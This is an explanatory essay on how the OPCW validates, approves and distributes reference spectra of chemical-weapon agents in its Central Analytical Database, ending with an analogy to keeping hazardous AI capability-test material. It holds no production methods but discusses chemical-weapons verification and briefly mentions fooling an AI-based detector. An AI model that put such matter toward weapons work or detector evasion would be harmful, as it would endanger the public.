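# Handling hazardous reference data in Chemical Weapons Convention verification, and what it suggests for a custodian of hazardous AI test material

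## Why inspectors need data and samples of the chemicals they ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, implements it. A state that has joined the treaty, called a "State Party", may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, must destroy any it has, and must let inspectors check. Inspectors sometimes have to identify what is in a barrel or a handful of soil, and the most dependable way to identify a chemical is to compare it with a known one. Enforcing the ban therefore requires people to hold measurements of the banned chemicals and small amounts of the chemicals themselves.

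### The treaty and the people who enforce it

The Convention's definition of a chemical weapon allows this work. Under Article II of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research, medicine and "protective purposes", which means work directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. A trace of nerve agent in a laboratory vial may therefore be lawful research material, subject to quantity limits for the most dangerous chemicals, even though the same agent in a shell is a weapon.

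Three lists, the schedules, identify the chemicals to which the Convention's verification measures apply. An annotated edition, the OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), gives the criteria for each:

- Schedule 1 is for chemicals with a history as weapons, or a high potential to become weapons, and with little or no peaceful use. Sarin and sulfur mustard are on it.
- Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities.
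- Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene, and that have served as weapons or could do so.

Someone who poisons people with a chemical that appears on none of the schedules still breaks the ban, because the schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is. Several entries in Schedule 1 also describe a family of chemicals by a general formula, and every chemical that fits the formula counts as listed. Inspectors may therefore have to recognise far more chemicals than the schedules have entries.

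All States Parties belong to the Conference of the States Parties, the OPCW's principal organ. The Conference elects 41 of them to the Executive Council for two-year terms, and the Council approves new entries in the OPCW's reference database. The Secretariat employs the OPCW's permanent staff, including the inspectors, and runs its laboratory. Secretariat staff may not take instructions from any government. A Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts advises on technical questions.

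The Secretariat sends much of its chemical analysis to designated laboratories, which are national laboratories that the OPCW has approved after testing them on samples with undisclosed contents. They may receive material from chemical plants, storage depots and investigations of alleged attacks, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, and the OPCW does not disclose which laboratory worked on which case. In March 2026 the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) listed 29 laboratories, 4 of them temporarily suspended, in 24 States Parties. A separate designation covers biomedical samples. China, India, Iran, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all have laboratories on the environmental list. Governments that distrust one another therefore rely on one another's chemists, which is much easier if everyone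 compares samples with the same reference data.

### How a chemist identifies an unknown substance

A sample from the field is rarely one pure chemical, so the chemist must first separate its components. After a suspected attack, a sample may contain the breakdown products of a weapon, contaminants from the surroundings and unexpected substances, as a working group of scientific advisers to the OPCW (2026) observed in a report on artificial intelligence.

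Gas chromatography does this by sending the vaporised sample through a long, narrow tube, the column, in a stream of gas such as helium. The column has a thin coating inside, and components that cling to it more take longer to come out at the far end. The OPCW's *Procedures for the Evaluation of Data* (2024) recommends a column 30 metres long and a quarter of a millimetre wide inside, in an oven that warms from 40 °C to 280 °C.

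The time at which a component emerges is a clue to its identity, but it varies with the particular column and oven. Chemists therefore convert it into a retention index, a position on a scale that they calibrate with simple straight-chain hydrocarbons called n-alkanes. An n-alkane with *n* carbon atoms has the index 100*n* by definition. Suppose that a component emerges at time *t*, between the alkane with *n* carbon atoms at time *t*ₙ and the next one at time *t*ₙ₊₁. With a steadily warming oven its index is approximately

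100 × [*n* + (*t* − *t*ₙ) / (*t*ₙ₊₁ − *t*ₙ)]

A component that comes out halfway between the alkanes with ten and eleven carbon atoms has an index of 1050. Another laboratory with the same kind of column should get nearly the same index, even if the times it measures are quite different.

Many chemicals can share a retention index, so the chemist needs a second, more specific measurement. In mass spectrometry, an instrument at the end of the column hits each component with a beam of electrons, breaking the molecules into charged fragments. The instrument sorts the fragments by their ratio of mass to charge and records how many there are of each, producing a pattern that looks like a bar chart. Molecules of one chemical tend to break in the same places and in similar proportions when the electrons have the same energy, so a laboratory in Singapore can recognise a pattern recorded in Switzerland.

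The chemist then compares the pattern with reference spectra, the recorded measurements of known chemicals. Software searches a library for the closest matches, and an analyst judges whether the best match is good enough. Forensic and environmental scientists also identify chemicals this way, and since 1988 they have used a general library maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to Lab Manager's *NIST Expands Mass Spectrometry Library to Improve Chemical Identification*.

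The OPCW has its own specialised, certified library of measurements of chemicals relevant to the Convention, the Central Analytical Database (OCAD). In January 2026 the OPCW (2026) announced version 28, which holds six kinds of data. Inspectors use a subset, the on-site database, which combines mass spectra with retention indices for use with the OPCW's own equipment.

The full database also includes data from other techniques. Infrared spectroscopy measures which frequencies of infrared light a molecule's bonds absorb, which helps a chemist work out which groups of atoms are present. Nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy records how atomic nuclei respond in a strong magnetic field, from which an expert can infer how the atoms are connected. Tandem mass spectrometry selects one ion and breaks it again. HSToday's *NIST Adds New Fingerprints to Chemical Identification Database* explains that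 libraries of these spectra help identify heavier compounds in liquids such as groundwater or blood. The sixth kind of data comes from high-resolution mass spectrometry, which measures the fragments' masses so precisely that a chemist can often deduce which elements they contain.

Agreement between several techniques is stronger evidence than a very close match in one. When two instruments measure different properties, a substance that sets off a false alarm in one is unlikely to do so in the other. The OPCW's advisers make this argument about field detectors, and it also applies in the laboratory.

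### Why a library of spectra is not enough

A library search identifies a chemical by matching its spectrum to a reference entry. Reference libraries cover only a fraction of existing molecules, and when a spectrum matches no entry, traditional analysis "hits a dead end", in the words of the OPCW's advisers. Adding a measured entry requires a real sample, so to record the mass spectrum of a nerve agent, someone has to make a small amount of it or get some from a laboratory that has made it. A ban with no exception for small samples would leave inspectors without the measurements they need to enforce it.

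Laboratories also need the physical chemical later, when they analyse a suspicious sample. A reference standard is a sample of a known chemical that the laboratory measures alongside the unknown one, using the same instrument and settings. If both emerge from the column at the same moment and break into the same fragments, differences between this instrument and the one that produced the library entry matter little. The standard also helps the laboratory work out how much of the chemical is present, by comparing the sample's signal with that of a known amount. It is just as important when a laboratory reports that a nerve agent is absent, because the laboratory should be able to show that its method would have detected the agent.

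Software may reduce the need to make dangerous chemicals just to measure them. AI models can now predict a molecule's spectrum from its structure, and the OPCW's advisers think such predictions could help identify chemicals that have no available standard material. They want the Secretariat to work with the designated laboratories to check the models against reference standards first, for scientific rigour and legal defensibility. That seems right, because accusing a state of using chemical weapons is grave, and a predicted spectrum that nobody has compared with the real substance would be poor evidence for it.

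### Hazardous matter, recognition data and production knowledge

A reference standard of a nerve agent can poison whoever handles it, but a laboratory can control it because it is a physical substance. The laboratory can weigh it, record the amount in a register, lock it up and check the stock against the register a year later. Giving some of it away reduces the laboratory's own stock by the same amount. When the work is over, the staff can destroy what remains in front of a witness.

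A reference spectrum can be copied without the original holder losing it, and no inspector can establish afterwards that every copy is gone. Sharing it is tolerable because it offers little to a person who wants to make a weapon. The OPCW's form for adding a mass spectrum to its database requires the chemical's name, structure and formula, the instrument settings, and a list of fragments with their intensities. The sample's source and purity are optional. Neither this form nor the one for retention indices has a field for the method of production. For scheduled chemicals, the OPCW's public editions of the schedules already give the name and often the structure, so the entry mainly adds the measurement.

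Recognition data of this sort carries some risk. Chemists routinely use spectra to confirm that a synthesis has worked, and a wrongdoer could do the same. An entry for a non-scheduled chemical may also draw attention to a substance that few people had thought of as a threat. The OPCW's advisers raise the more exotic possibility that an adversary who understands an AI-based detector could design a hazardous molecule whose spectrum the detector would mistake for that of a harmless one. These risks justify some care over who gets the data, although the data would help a wrongdoer confirm a synthesis or fool a detector only if they could already make the chemical.

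A recipe differs because it directly helps someone make the chemical. It also copies as easily as a spectrum, so a register or a locked cabinet gives far less protection once one reader has passed it on. How much harm it does depends on the reader. Historically, according to the OPCW's advisers, would-be producers of chemical weapons also needed equipment, starting materials, and extensive tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained by troubleshooting and scaling up real reactions. The advisers add that AI planning tools can now do some of the intellectual work, such as finding a route and choosing reagents. Materials and equipment remain obstacles, but if the advisers are right, a written fragment of production knowledge is more useful to an unskilled reader than it used to be.

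People who test AI systems face a similar difficulty. Capability evaluations test what a system can do, in this case whether it could help someone cause mass harm. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review that the UK government commissioned, includes such evaluations among its risk management practices, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The OPCW's advisers suggest that similar tests before release may suit AI tools for planning chemical synthesis. But an examiner who wants to know whether a model gives dangerous help may have to ask it dangerous questions and be able to tell whether the answers are correct. The questions, answer keys, grading guides and model outputs can then become hazardous test material, meaning material that would help a wrongdoer. Some of it will be much closer to instructions for making a weapon than to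 identifying data such as spectra. Governments that want to rely on one another's results have a reason to share a common set of tests, but each additional copy increases the risk of a leak. One solution would be a custodian, a body that keeps the material and controls who may use it and how. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, as its advisers acknowledge, which leaves open who could keep such material on behalf of many states.

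## How a measurement enters the Central Analytical Database

Any laboratory may offer a measurement for the Central Analytical Database, but it becomes an entry only after specialists have found it technically valid and governments have approved it. The specialists sit on the Validation Group, which judges proposed data under rules the Secretariat publishes as the OPCW's *Procedures for the Evaluation of Data to Be Included* (2024). The governments' role dates from 1997, when the Executive Council adopted a mechanism for updating the database (EC-IV/DEC.2) and the Conference of the States Parties approved it. The Validation Group planned to finish revising its rules by 15 August 2026, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-First Meeting of the Validation Group* (2026), so some thresholds in the 2024 edition may have changed.

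### What the contributor submits

Suppose a national laboratory has lawfully made a small amount of a Schedule 1 chemical and recorded its mass spectrum. The laboratory sends the Secretariat the spectrum as an electronic file, with a form. Each of the database's six kinds of data has its own form, but all of them include the contributor's name and address, the chemical's name, structure and schedule number, and its Chemical Abstracts Service registry number if it has one. The 2024 edition added a requirement to write the structure as a SMILES string, a line of text that chemical software can read. SMILES strings make a large library easier to load into a program, though they add no chemical fact to a drawing of the molecule.

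Each dataset also has a code, such as 07-2-0347. In the OPCW's examples, the first number corresponds to the laboratory (07 is Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland) and the second to the technique (2 for mass spectra, 4 for retention indices). The third appears to be a running number.

The remaining fields mostly describe the measurement:

| Kind of data | What the contributor must report | Sample purity and source |
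|---|---|---|
| Mass spectrum | Instrument; column, oven programme and carrier gas; ion source temperature; electron energy; scan range; list of ions with their intensities | Optional |
| Retention index | Instrument; column dimensions, coating and film thickness; oven programme; carrier gas and flow; injection and detection systems; n-alkane standards; spread of repeated measurements on control chemicals | Optional |
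| Nuclear magnetic resonance | Solvent; reference signal; spectrometer frequency; nucleus; sample temperature; width of the spectrum; labelled peaks | Optional |
| Infrared | Phase of the sample; instrument type; sampling and measurement modes; range and resolution; baseline correction | Optional |
| Tandem mass spectrum | Instrument; inlet conditions; ionisation type and mode; collision gas, pressure and energy; scan range | Optional |
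| High-resolution mass spectrum | Instrument; inlet conditions; electron energy; mass resolution; scan range; elemental composition and mass error of at least two main fragments | No field |

None of the six forms has a field for how the laboratory made the chemical. The rules do mention "sample preparation" in two places. A contributor of an infrared spectrum must state how it prepared the sample for measurement, and evaluators who work outside the Group's scheduled meetings receive a discussion of the preparation method along with the data file. Analytical chemists normally use the phrase to mean getting a sample ready for an instrument, for example by dissolving it, and not synthesizing the chemical.

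This keeps the hazard of a record low, and some of its contents are already public. The Validation Group's reports, which are on the OPCW's website, list the name and schedule number of every dataset the Group recommends and give the retention indices in full.

Entries for non-scheduled chemicals are slightly more revealing. The Group labels many of these chemicals by their relation to a scheduled family, such as a breakdown product, an impurity from synthesis or, for some families, a precursor. A reader can infer from the label that two chemicals are connected, but the label contains no quantities, conditions or steps.

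Chemical forensics is the attempt to work out where a sample came from or how someone made it, often from traces of impurities. Adding data collected for this purpose would bring the database closer to production knowledge. The OPCW's *Report of the Sixtieth Meeting of the Validation Group* (2025) records that the group discussed the subject in September 2025 and recommended against altering the database to hold such data "at this time". The report gives no reason, so the decision cannot be assumed to be a security measure.

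Leaving out the sample's history also makes a spectrum harder to evaluate. Evaluators may not know who made the chemical or how pure it was, so they have to look for mistakes in the measurement itself.

### Why mass spectra and retention indices come in pairs

The Group accepts a mass spectrum only with a retention index, if the laboratory can obtain one, and accepts a retention index only with a mass spectrum or an infrared spectrum. Many chemicals can share a retention index. A mass spectrum alone may not distinguish isomers, which have the same atoms joined in different ways, because they can break into nearly identical fragments, but isomers often leave the column at different times.

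The retention index formula places a chemical between the n-alkanes that emerge just before and just after it. In an invented example, one laboratory sees the alkane with 11 carbon atoms emerge after 12.40 minutes, the chemical after 13.00 and the alkane with 12 carbon atoms after 13.90. The index is 100 × [11 + 0.60/1.50], or 1140. A second laboratory has a slightly shorter column and gets 11.80, 12.37 and 13.20 minutes for the same three substances. Its index is 100 × [11 + 0.57/1.40], or about 1141.

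The chemical came out 38 seconds earlier in the second laboratory, but the indices differ by one unit. If the second laboratory had not run its own alkanes, it would have had to convert its 12.37 minutes using the first laboratory's scale, giving an index of about 1098.

The straight-line formula works because successive alkanes emerge at roughly even intervals while the oven warms at a constant rate. The OPCW recommends two minutes at 40 °C, a rise of 10 °C per minute to 280 °C, and ten minutes at that temperature. The formula is less accurate during the two periods of constant temperature. Contributors must also measure one alkane that emerges before the chemical and one that emerges after it, so that they don't extrapolate an index beyond their calibration. Some laboratories have extended the calibration to submit data on chemicals that emerge later than everything in the OPCW's standard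 test mixture. In April 2025 the Validation Group encouraged the Secretariat to consider what this means for inspectors' equipment, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fifty-Ninth Meeting of the Validation Group* (2025).

Two limits catch unreliable indices. The laboratory measures control chemicals repeatedly, and the standard deviation of their indices must be below 10 units. Two independent measurements of the same chemical should agree within about 20 units, after any correction for the type of column. In the first invented laboratory, 20 units would be 18 seconds.

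A single index also needs support from an independent measurement or from a series of closely related chemicals, whose indices should rise regularly as the molecules grow. Such support is hard to find for a class of chemicals that few laboratories have measured. When comparison data are lacking, the Group suggests that the laboratory repeat the measurement on a second instrument using the same method. The laboratory can also add a high-resolution spectrum, or use a gentler ionisation that keeps the molecule whole and so confirms its mass. For chemicals whose entries have only a mass spectrum, contributors may submit a calculated index, but they must explain the method, estimate its uncertainty and test it on at least three similar chemicals with measured indices.

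The Group tightened the pairing rule in April 2025. If a mass spectrum passes but its retention index fails, the spectrum is now held back and the laboratory must resubmit both. If the spectrum fails, the index fails too. The Group allows an exception for isomers with several indices. At its next meeting, in September 2025, it recommended 29 mass spectra of scheduled chemicals and 29 matching retention indices.

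### What the other tests guard against

Evaluators discard a mass spectrum if it contains fragments that the known rules of fragmentation cannot explain and that do not appear in spectra of similar chemicals. Such fragments usually point to contamination or a wrong structure. The scan must start at mass 40 or lower and continue to 50 units above the mass of the molecule. A narrower scan could miss small fragments or a heavier contaminant. Two or more peaks at or near full height are also suspicious, because an overloaded detector flattens tall peaks and distorts their relative heights.

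Isotopes provide a more precise test. About a quarter of chlorine atoms are two mass units heavier than the rest, so a fragment with one chlorine atom has a companion peak two mass units higher and roughly a third as tall. Evaluators calculate the pattern that the fragment's formula should produce and compare it with the spectrum. For companion peaks below 10% of the tallest peak in the spectrum, the measured height may differ from the calculated height by at most one percentage point.

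In the OPCW's worked example, a fragment has one chlorine and one sulfur atom. In theory, the peak one unit above the main one should be 4.2%, but the laboratory measured 6.1%. The whole spectrum is rejected because of this 1.9-point difference.

The limit for larger peaks is less clear. The written rule allows a peak to deviate by "10.0% of its theoretical value". In the same example, a peak that should be 36.5% measures 32.2%, a gap of 4.3 percentage points. Read literally, the rule allows only 3.65 points, but the peak still passes in the example. Evaluators who follow the example are allowing a deviation of ten percentage points.

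Tandem mass spectra need a different safeguard because the fragments depend heavily on how hard the selected ion collides with the gas in the instrument. Contributors record each chemical at low, medium and high collision energy. One example in the OPCW's rules, from a Swedish laboratory, uses 7, 15 and 25 electronvolts. A gentle collision tends to leave the selected ion visible in the spectrum, while a hard one produces smaller fragments. The rules require the selected ion to appear in at least one of the spectra. A laboratory that later uses slightly different settings is more likely to find a comparable spectrum if the database has all three.

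Nominal energies are not quite comparable between instruments, so contributors also send spectra of tributyl phosphate, a common industrial chemical, recorded under the same conditions. For negatively charged ions they use dibutyl phosphate instead. If the tributyl phosphate breaks up more than an evaluator would expect, the instrument is probably giving every ion more energy than its settings indicate. Any laboratory can buy tributyl phosphate and repeat the comparison without handling a chemical weapon.

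High-resolution spectra must be accurate to within 2.5 parts per million for the main fragments, which is 0.0005 units at mass 200. This limit helps analysts avoid assigning the wrong elements to a fragment. For example, three carbon atoms have a mass of 36.0000, while one sulfur and four hydrogen atoms have a mass of 36.0034. An ordinary spectrum would show 36 for both. Swapping one group for the other in a fragment of mass 200 changes its mass by about 17 parts per million, well above the limit. The instrument must also be able to separate fragments about 0.02 units apart at that mass, because two merged peaks could produce a precise but meaningless number.

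The tests for the other two techniques concern purity and consistency. In a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, the contributor marks every impurity with an asterisk, and no impurity signal may overlap the chemical's signals. An infrared spectrum must agree with existing infrared data for the chemical or be supported by an accepted spectrum of another kind, measured on the same sample.

Most of these tests compare a submission with theory, with related entries or with its own companion data. The rules do not generally require a second laboratory to remake the chemical and repeat the measurement. This is sensible because each repetition would put more nerve agent in more places, but it means the Group may not notice when a contributor has misidentified its own sample.

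### How the evaluators decide

At least three evaluators with experience of the technique review each dataset. They fill in a checklist and send written comments to the coordinator for that technique before the meeting, using these codes:

| Code | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A | Accepted | The Group can recommend the data |
| B | Accepted subject to minor corrections | The Secretariat corrects the data, with the contributor's help if needed, and the Group does not evaluate them again |
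| DIS | To be discussed | The evaluators settle the matter among themselves; DIS is never a final result |
| N | Not accepted | The contributor receives the reasons and may submit corrected data, with an "r" added to the code |
| P | Postponed | The data wait for corrections or further evidence |

The Group gives B to every dataset whose chemical name it changes under its own naming rules, so a B need not mean that the measurement had a fault. The OPCW's *Procedures for the Evaluation of Data to Be Included* (2023) also had a code C, for data that the Group accepted in principle but that needed major corrections. The 2024 edition dropped this code, so the Group now initially refuses data with a serious error.

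Technical approval requires at least three evaluators to approve the data in writing. They must discuss any differences and reach a consensus, so a majority is not enough. If fewer than three can attend the meeting, the data can pass only if all the evaluators have already approved them in writing. Otherwise the decision moves to a later meeting.

Between meetings, the OPCW's laboratory can also submit mass spectra and retention indices to the Group, with an explanation of the important ions and a comparison with similar chemicals. Three evaluators from each of the two subgroups must then approve the data, and any member of the whole Group can block it by objecting.

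A government must nominate each member through the national office that deals with the OPCW, and send a curriculum vitae showing expertise in analytical chemistry. Members need not work for a designated laboratory. In April 2026, Brian Mayer of the United States chaired the Group. Arkady Braun of Russia coordinated the mass spectrometry subgroup, Armando Alcaraz of the United States coordinated the infrared spectroscopy subgroup, and Damian Magiera and Marc-Michael Blum, both of Germany, coordinated the other two. The scientists choose at least some of their own coordinators; Braun's subgroup had elected him a year earlier.

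Applying the criteria takes judgement, and the Group sometimes changes them. In April 2024 it removed an isotope test from the submission requirements for high-resolution spectra and approved seven entries that it had postponed at the previous meeting (OPCW, 2024). Evaluators must still find the isotope pattern reasonable, so standards did not necessarily fall. A postponed entry may therefore be a sound measurement that does not fit the current rule.

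Many postponed entries were weak, though, and the Group rejected most of the about 100 it reviewed in April 2026. It also agreed that contributors should normally send corrections within a year. Retention indices that lack comparison data may stay postponed indefinitely, because another laboratory may not measure a related chemical for a long time.

### Approval, certification and release

The Validation Group sends its recommendations to the Director-General, the head of the Secretariat, who proposes them to the Executive Council. States Parties can ask for copies of the underlying data and raise concerns with the Secretariat before the Council meets. The OPCW listed the database as a separate item on the Council's July 2025 agenda.

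In that round, the Validation Group met on 9 and 10 April 2025. On 6 May the Director-General put forward the OPCW's *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Non-Scheduled Chemicals* (2025), and on 8 July the Council approved new data on scheduled and non-scheduled chemicals. The OPCW released version 28 of the database, with those data, on 19 January 2026. A record that met every date would have taken a little over nine months from the Group's meeting to release. The Group also wants submissions six weeks before it meets, so the whole process would have taken nearly eleven months.

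The OPCW certifies the full database and the on-site database before release, under a Council decision of October 2010 (EC-62/DEC.3) whose title covers both "authentication" and "certification". Certification applies to the finished database, after its individual entries have been approved. This extra step is useful because a file can change after a committee has approved its contents. If an inspector and a host government disagree about a match, they first need to know that they are both using the official version.

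Version 20 dates from 2018 and version 27 from January 2025, so the OPCW has produced roughly one version a year. Its release notes for versions 27 and 28 do not give the total number of entries, but the lists of recommendations give some idea of growth. The Group recommended 20 mass spectra of scheduled chemicals in April 2025, 29 in September 2025 and 48 in April 2026. The codes provide another hint, since the running number for mass spectra under Spiez Laboratory's prefix had passed 3,650 by September 2025, though it may include data that the Group rejected.

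The Group collects data selectively. In April 2026, it decided not to pursue data on about 50 relatives of the riot control agent CS because the general library of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already included them.

### How errors come out again

The Secretariat may correct misprints and minor errors in approved entries without going back to the Council. If new data differ significantly from an existing entry, the Group evaluates them under the normal rules and documents any replacement, which then goes through the Director-General again. The Group can readily drop the worst entry when a chemical has several, but if the only entry is poor, the rules make a new measurement a priority, since inspectors would otherwise have nothing to compare a sample with.

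In July 2025 the Council approved the removal of 7 mass spectra and 18 retention indices listed in the OPCW's *Lists of Approved Data Recommended for Removal* (2025). Of these 25 entries, 23 were duplicates. The other two, a mass spectrum and a retention index for the same chemical, had the wrong name and structure. If a laboratory mislabels a sample and takes both measurements from it, the two will agree, so requiring both does not protect against this error.

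No State Party raised concerns about the removals. The Validation Group had identified the 25 entries at its meetings in September 2024 and April 2025, so some known errors and duplicates stayed in the approved database for about ten months while the removals were processed. Duplicates do little harm, but a wrong structure is more serious, and a faster way to warn users would be worth having.

### What political approval costs and buys

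In 2025, the Council took nine weeks to approve the Director-General's proposal for version 28. The longest wait was the more than six months between approval and release. Bypassing the Council would therefore have saved less than a quarter of the nine months between the experts' meeting and the release. Version 27 was released three months after its approval in October 2024, according to the OPCW.

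A shortage of measurements probably slows the database more. In November 2019 the Conference added new families of chemicals to Schedule 1, and the Group was still recommending spectra of chemicals in those families in April 2026. Somebody has to make or obtain each chemical before its spectrum can be measured. The Group has been looking for ways to attract more contributors, and in April 2025 it noted that nobody since 2015 had comprehensively analysed which data the database most needed.

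The backlog of data on non-scheduled chemicals is the strongest evidence that separating technical from political approval can cause long delays. By 2024 the Group had evaluated about 350 datasets on these chemicals that had never gone to the Council for approval. In September 2025 it re-evaluated some that it had first examined between its 22nd and 30th meetings. If the Group met twice a year then, as it does now, the oldest of these had been waiting since about 2005. The meeting reports do not give a reason for the delay, which may have been due to neglect as much as politics.

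Meanwhile the Group kept a separate working database, which by April 2026 had about 300 more datasets than the approved one. The members then concluded that the difference did not justify maintaining two databases, and recommended adding the extra data to the approved one.

The nine-week wait gives governments a chance to object before anyone knows whose samples the data will help to identify. A state is more likely to judge a spectrum fairly when no accusation depends on it. If inspectors later match a sample to that spectrum, the state's representatives will find it hard to argue that the Secretariat invented the reference, because they could have requested the data and objected earlier. The Council adds no chemical expertise, and a government that wants to reject a finding can still attack how inspectors collected or handled the sample. Even so, nine weeks seems a reasonable wait when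 the chemical is already familiar. It could be too long for a new agent that someone has just used in an attack, and the rules for evaluating data between meetings shorten only the experts' part of the process.

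## Who receives the database and what inspectors may use on site

The OPCW gives governments copies of the finished database fairly freely, but it sets much stricter limits on what its own inspectors may do with the same data inside a chemical plant.

### Who can get a copy

The OPCW addressed its January 2026 announcement of version 28 of the database to States Parties. Copies on DVD and USB drive are available at the documentation counter in its main building in The Hague and at its Centre for Chemistry and Technology. The OPCW also offers a download to those who email a request. This makes getting a copy easier than it was for version 26, in May 2024, and version 27, which the OPCW offered only on disc or drive, on request, from the counter.

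None of the three announcements contains terms of use. The OPCW does not state in them whether a university chemist may ask for a copy directly or must go through a government, or whether recipients may pass a copy on. It may, however, attach conditions when it answers a request.

Under Article VII of the Convention, a State Party must treat as confidential any information it receives "in confidence" from the OPCW, and may use it only for its rights and duties under the treaty. This rule covers the database only if the OPCW provides it in confidence, which is unclear from the announcements. The announcement for version 27 is marked "OPCW OFFICIAL", but that marking applies to the announcement itself, which is public on the OPCW's website, and does not settle the status of the spectra.

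Even a clear ban on onward sharing would depend on national law. In a count for the Conference's 2023 session, the OPCW found that 119 of its 193 members had laws that fully protected confidential information and 9 had laws that did so in part. A spectrum that is safe from disclosure in one country may have little legal protection in another, and the OPCW cannot recall a file once a national laboratory has copied it.

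Some of the database's contents are available elsewhere. Anyone can read the retention indices in the Validation Group's reports or buy the general NIST library. According to the OPCW, the Group dropped about 50 relatives of the riot control agent CS because that library covered them. The OPCW has not published a figure for the total overlap, and 50 relatives of one agent are a poor basis for estimating it. Entries for the newest families in Schedule 1 may well be much harder to find outside the database.

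### The names are public

The OPCW is open about which chemicals are on its lists. Its Handbook on Chemicals identifies scheduled chemicals by name, place in the schedules and registry number, and gives the codes that customs officers use for traded goods. A company can use it to check whether it has to declare a product. The handbook follows the same naming rules as the Central Analytical Database, so a reader can match chemicals between the two without converting names.

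The 2024 edition of the *Handbook on Chemicals* contains 2,236 chemicals, according to a page about it by the NACWC, India's national office for the Convention. These are all the scheduled chemicals that States Parties declared from 1997 to the end of 2023. A larger public database on the OPCW's website has 35,942 scheduled chemicals, including those in the Handbook. The OPCW therefore publicly names 33,706 scheduled chemicals that no State Party had declared by the end of 2023. Neither list is complete, because some entries in the schedules cover whole families of chemicals.

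The OPCW has good reason to publish a searchable list of scheduled chemicals, since a company cannot declare a chemical that it does not know is on the list. But a person looking for ideas would learn more from the list than from a mass spectrum, which is useful only once there is a sample to measure. Publishing the list therefore suggests that the OPCW's main fear about its data is not that it would draw attention to dangerous chemicals. It also means that withholding the spectra protects fairly little about the scheduled chemicals themselves.

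Non-scheduled chemicals are a partial exception, because no public handbook lists which of them matter to inspectors. But the Council's decisions include their names too, with a justification for each.

### The smaller library that inspectors carry

The database that inspectors take on site leaves out infrared, nuclear magnetic resonance, and tandem and high-resolution mass spectrometry data. These data would be of little use with the gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer that the team brings.

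The library's contents also depend on how inspectors may prepare a sample. Some breakdown products of nerve agents do not vaporise easily, so they would not get through the column untreated. A chemist can first derivatise them, which means reacting them with a reagent that attaches a more volatile group. The derivative has its own spectrum and retention index, so it needs its own entry. Inspectors may use only approved reagents in the field, so an entry for a derivative they are not allowed to make would be of no use to them.

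In April 2026 the Validation Group set out which categories belong in the field library, as the OPCW reported:

| Category | In the on-site database? |
|---|---|
| Scheduled chemicals derivatised with approved reagents | Yes |
| Non-scheduled chemicals | Yes |
| Scheduled chemicals derivatised with reagents not approved for the field | No |
| Non-scheduled chemicals derivatised with reagents not approved for the field | No |
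| Old chemical weapons and related chemicals | No |

"Old" here legally means made before 1925, or made from 1925 to 1946 and since deteriorated too far to use. An inspector at a modern factory has little reason to look for such weapons.

The team can then use a selection programme to narrow the on-site database further during an inspection. If the host allows only scheduled chemicals, the team can run the analysis with those alone.

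### How governments won a veto over part of the library

The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* warns British firms that a State Party cannot refuse sampling and analysis. The inspected State Party can, however, limit the reference data inspectors use to identify what is in a sample, because they need its agreement to use data on non-scheduled chemicals.

The OPCW traces this rule to May 1997, its first month, when the Conference adopted a decision on the original database. The decision drew on data that a preparatory commission had approved. The commission had already removed the gas chromatography data of four chemicals (OPCW, 1997). That October, the OPCW issued a correction that deleted the schedule numbers of five mass spectra (OPCW, 1997), probably because those five chemicals were not on the schedules. If so, the library contained some non-scheduled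 chemicals from the start. Later decisions cite both the original decision and its correction as authority for asking the host.

The question became pressing when the Validation Group wanted to add many more chemicals. The OPCW (2017) reported that the Group discussed a list of non-scheduled chemicals from its working database at its March 2017 meeting. The first tables of the list sent to the Council consist of breakdown products, impurities and by-products related to the sarin, tabun and VX families of nerve agents. Such chemicals might remain at a site after the agent itself has gone.

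The OPCW's draft decision *Lists of New Validated Data of Non-Scheduled Chemicals* (2017), dated 19 May, described the use of such data in inspections as "subject to negotiation" between the inspection team and the inspected State Party, but only in its preamble. The Executive Council was due to consider the draft in July. The Director-General revised his note on the subject on 11 October, the second day of the Council's October session. The Council adopted the decision on 13 October, as recorded in the OPCW's *Report of the Eighty-Sixth Session of the Executive Council* (2017).

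The final text was firmer than the draft. Under it, use of the data is "subject to the inspected State Party's agreement", and the OPCW repeated this condition in the operative part of the decision. The final text also cited the 1997 decision, which the draft had not, and added that States Parties could still raise concerns about the data.

Before the July session, no government had sent the Secretariat any concerns about including the data, and the Council eventually approved the lists. The argument therefore seems to have been about who would control the use of the data, not whether the spectra were accurate. None of these documents names the governments that wanted the change or gives their reasons.

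The difference between negotiation and agreement matters because a host in a negotiation is expected to answer the inspectors' case, even if it ends up refusing. If agreement is required, the host can decline without giving a reason, and the inspectors carry on with the smaller library.

Letting the host decide is defensible. Inspectors on a routine factory inspection are there only to check the declaration, confirm that nobody is making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and make sure that scheduled chemicals are not going to prohibited uses. A company may lawfully hold a non-scheduled chemical for reasons it is entitled to keep private. If inspectors report it, the company may face suspicion over a substance it had no duty to declare, and a competitor may learn something about its process.

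The argument against letting an inspected state veto searches for unscheduled chemicals is that weapons decay. Nerve agents react with water, and an inspector who may look only for the agent could miss the breakdown products that show it was there. Some of these products are on the schedules, so the inspector could still look for them, but a veto over the others is most valuable to a state that has something to hide. A refusal might look suspicious, though that is a weak deterrent if innocent governments habitually refuse out of caution.

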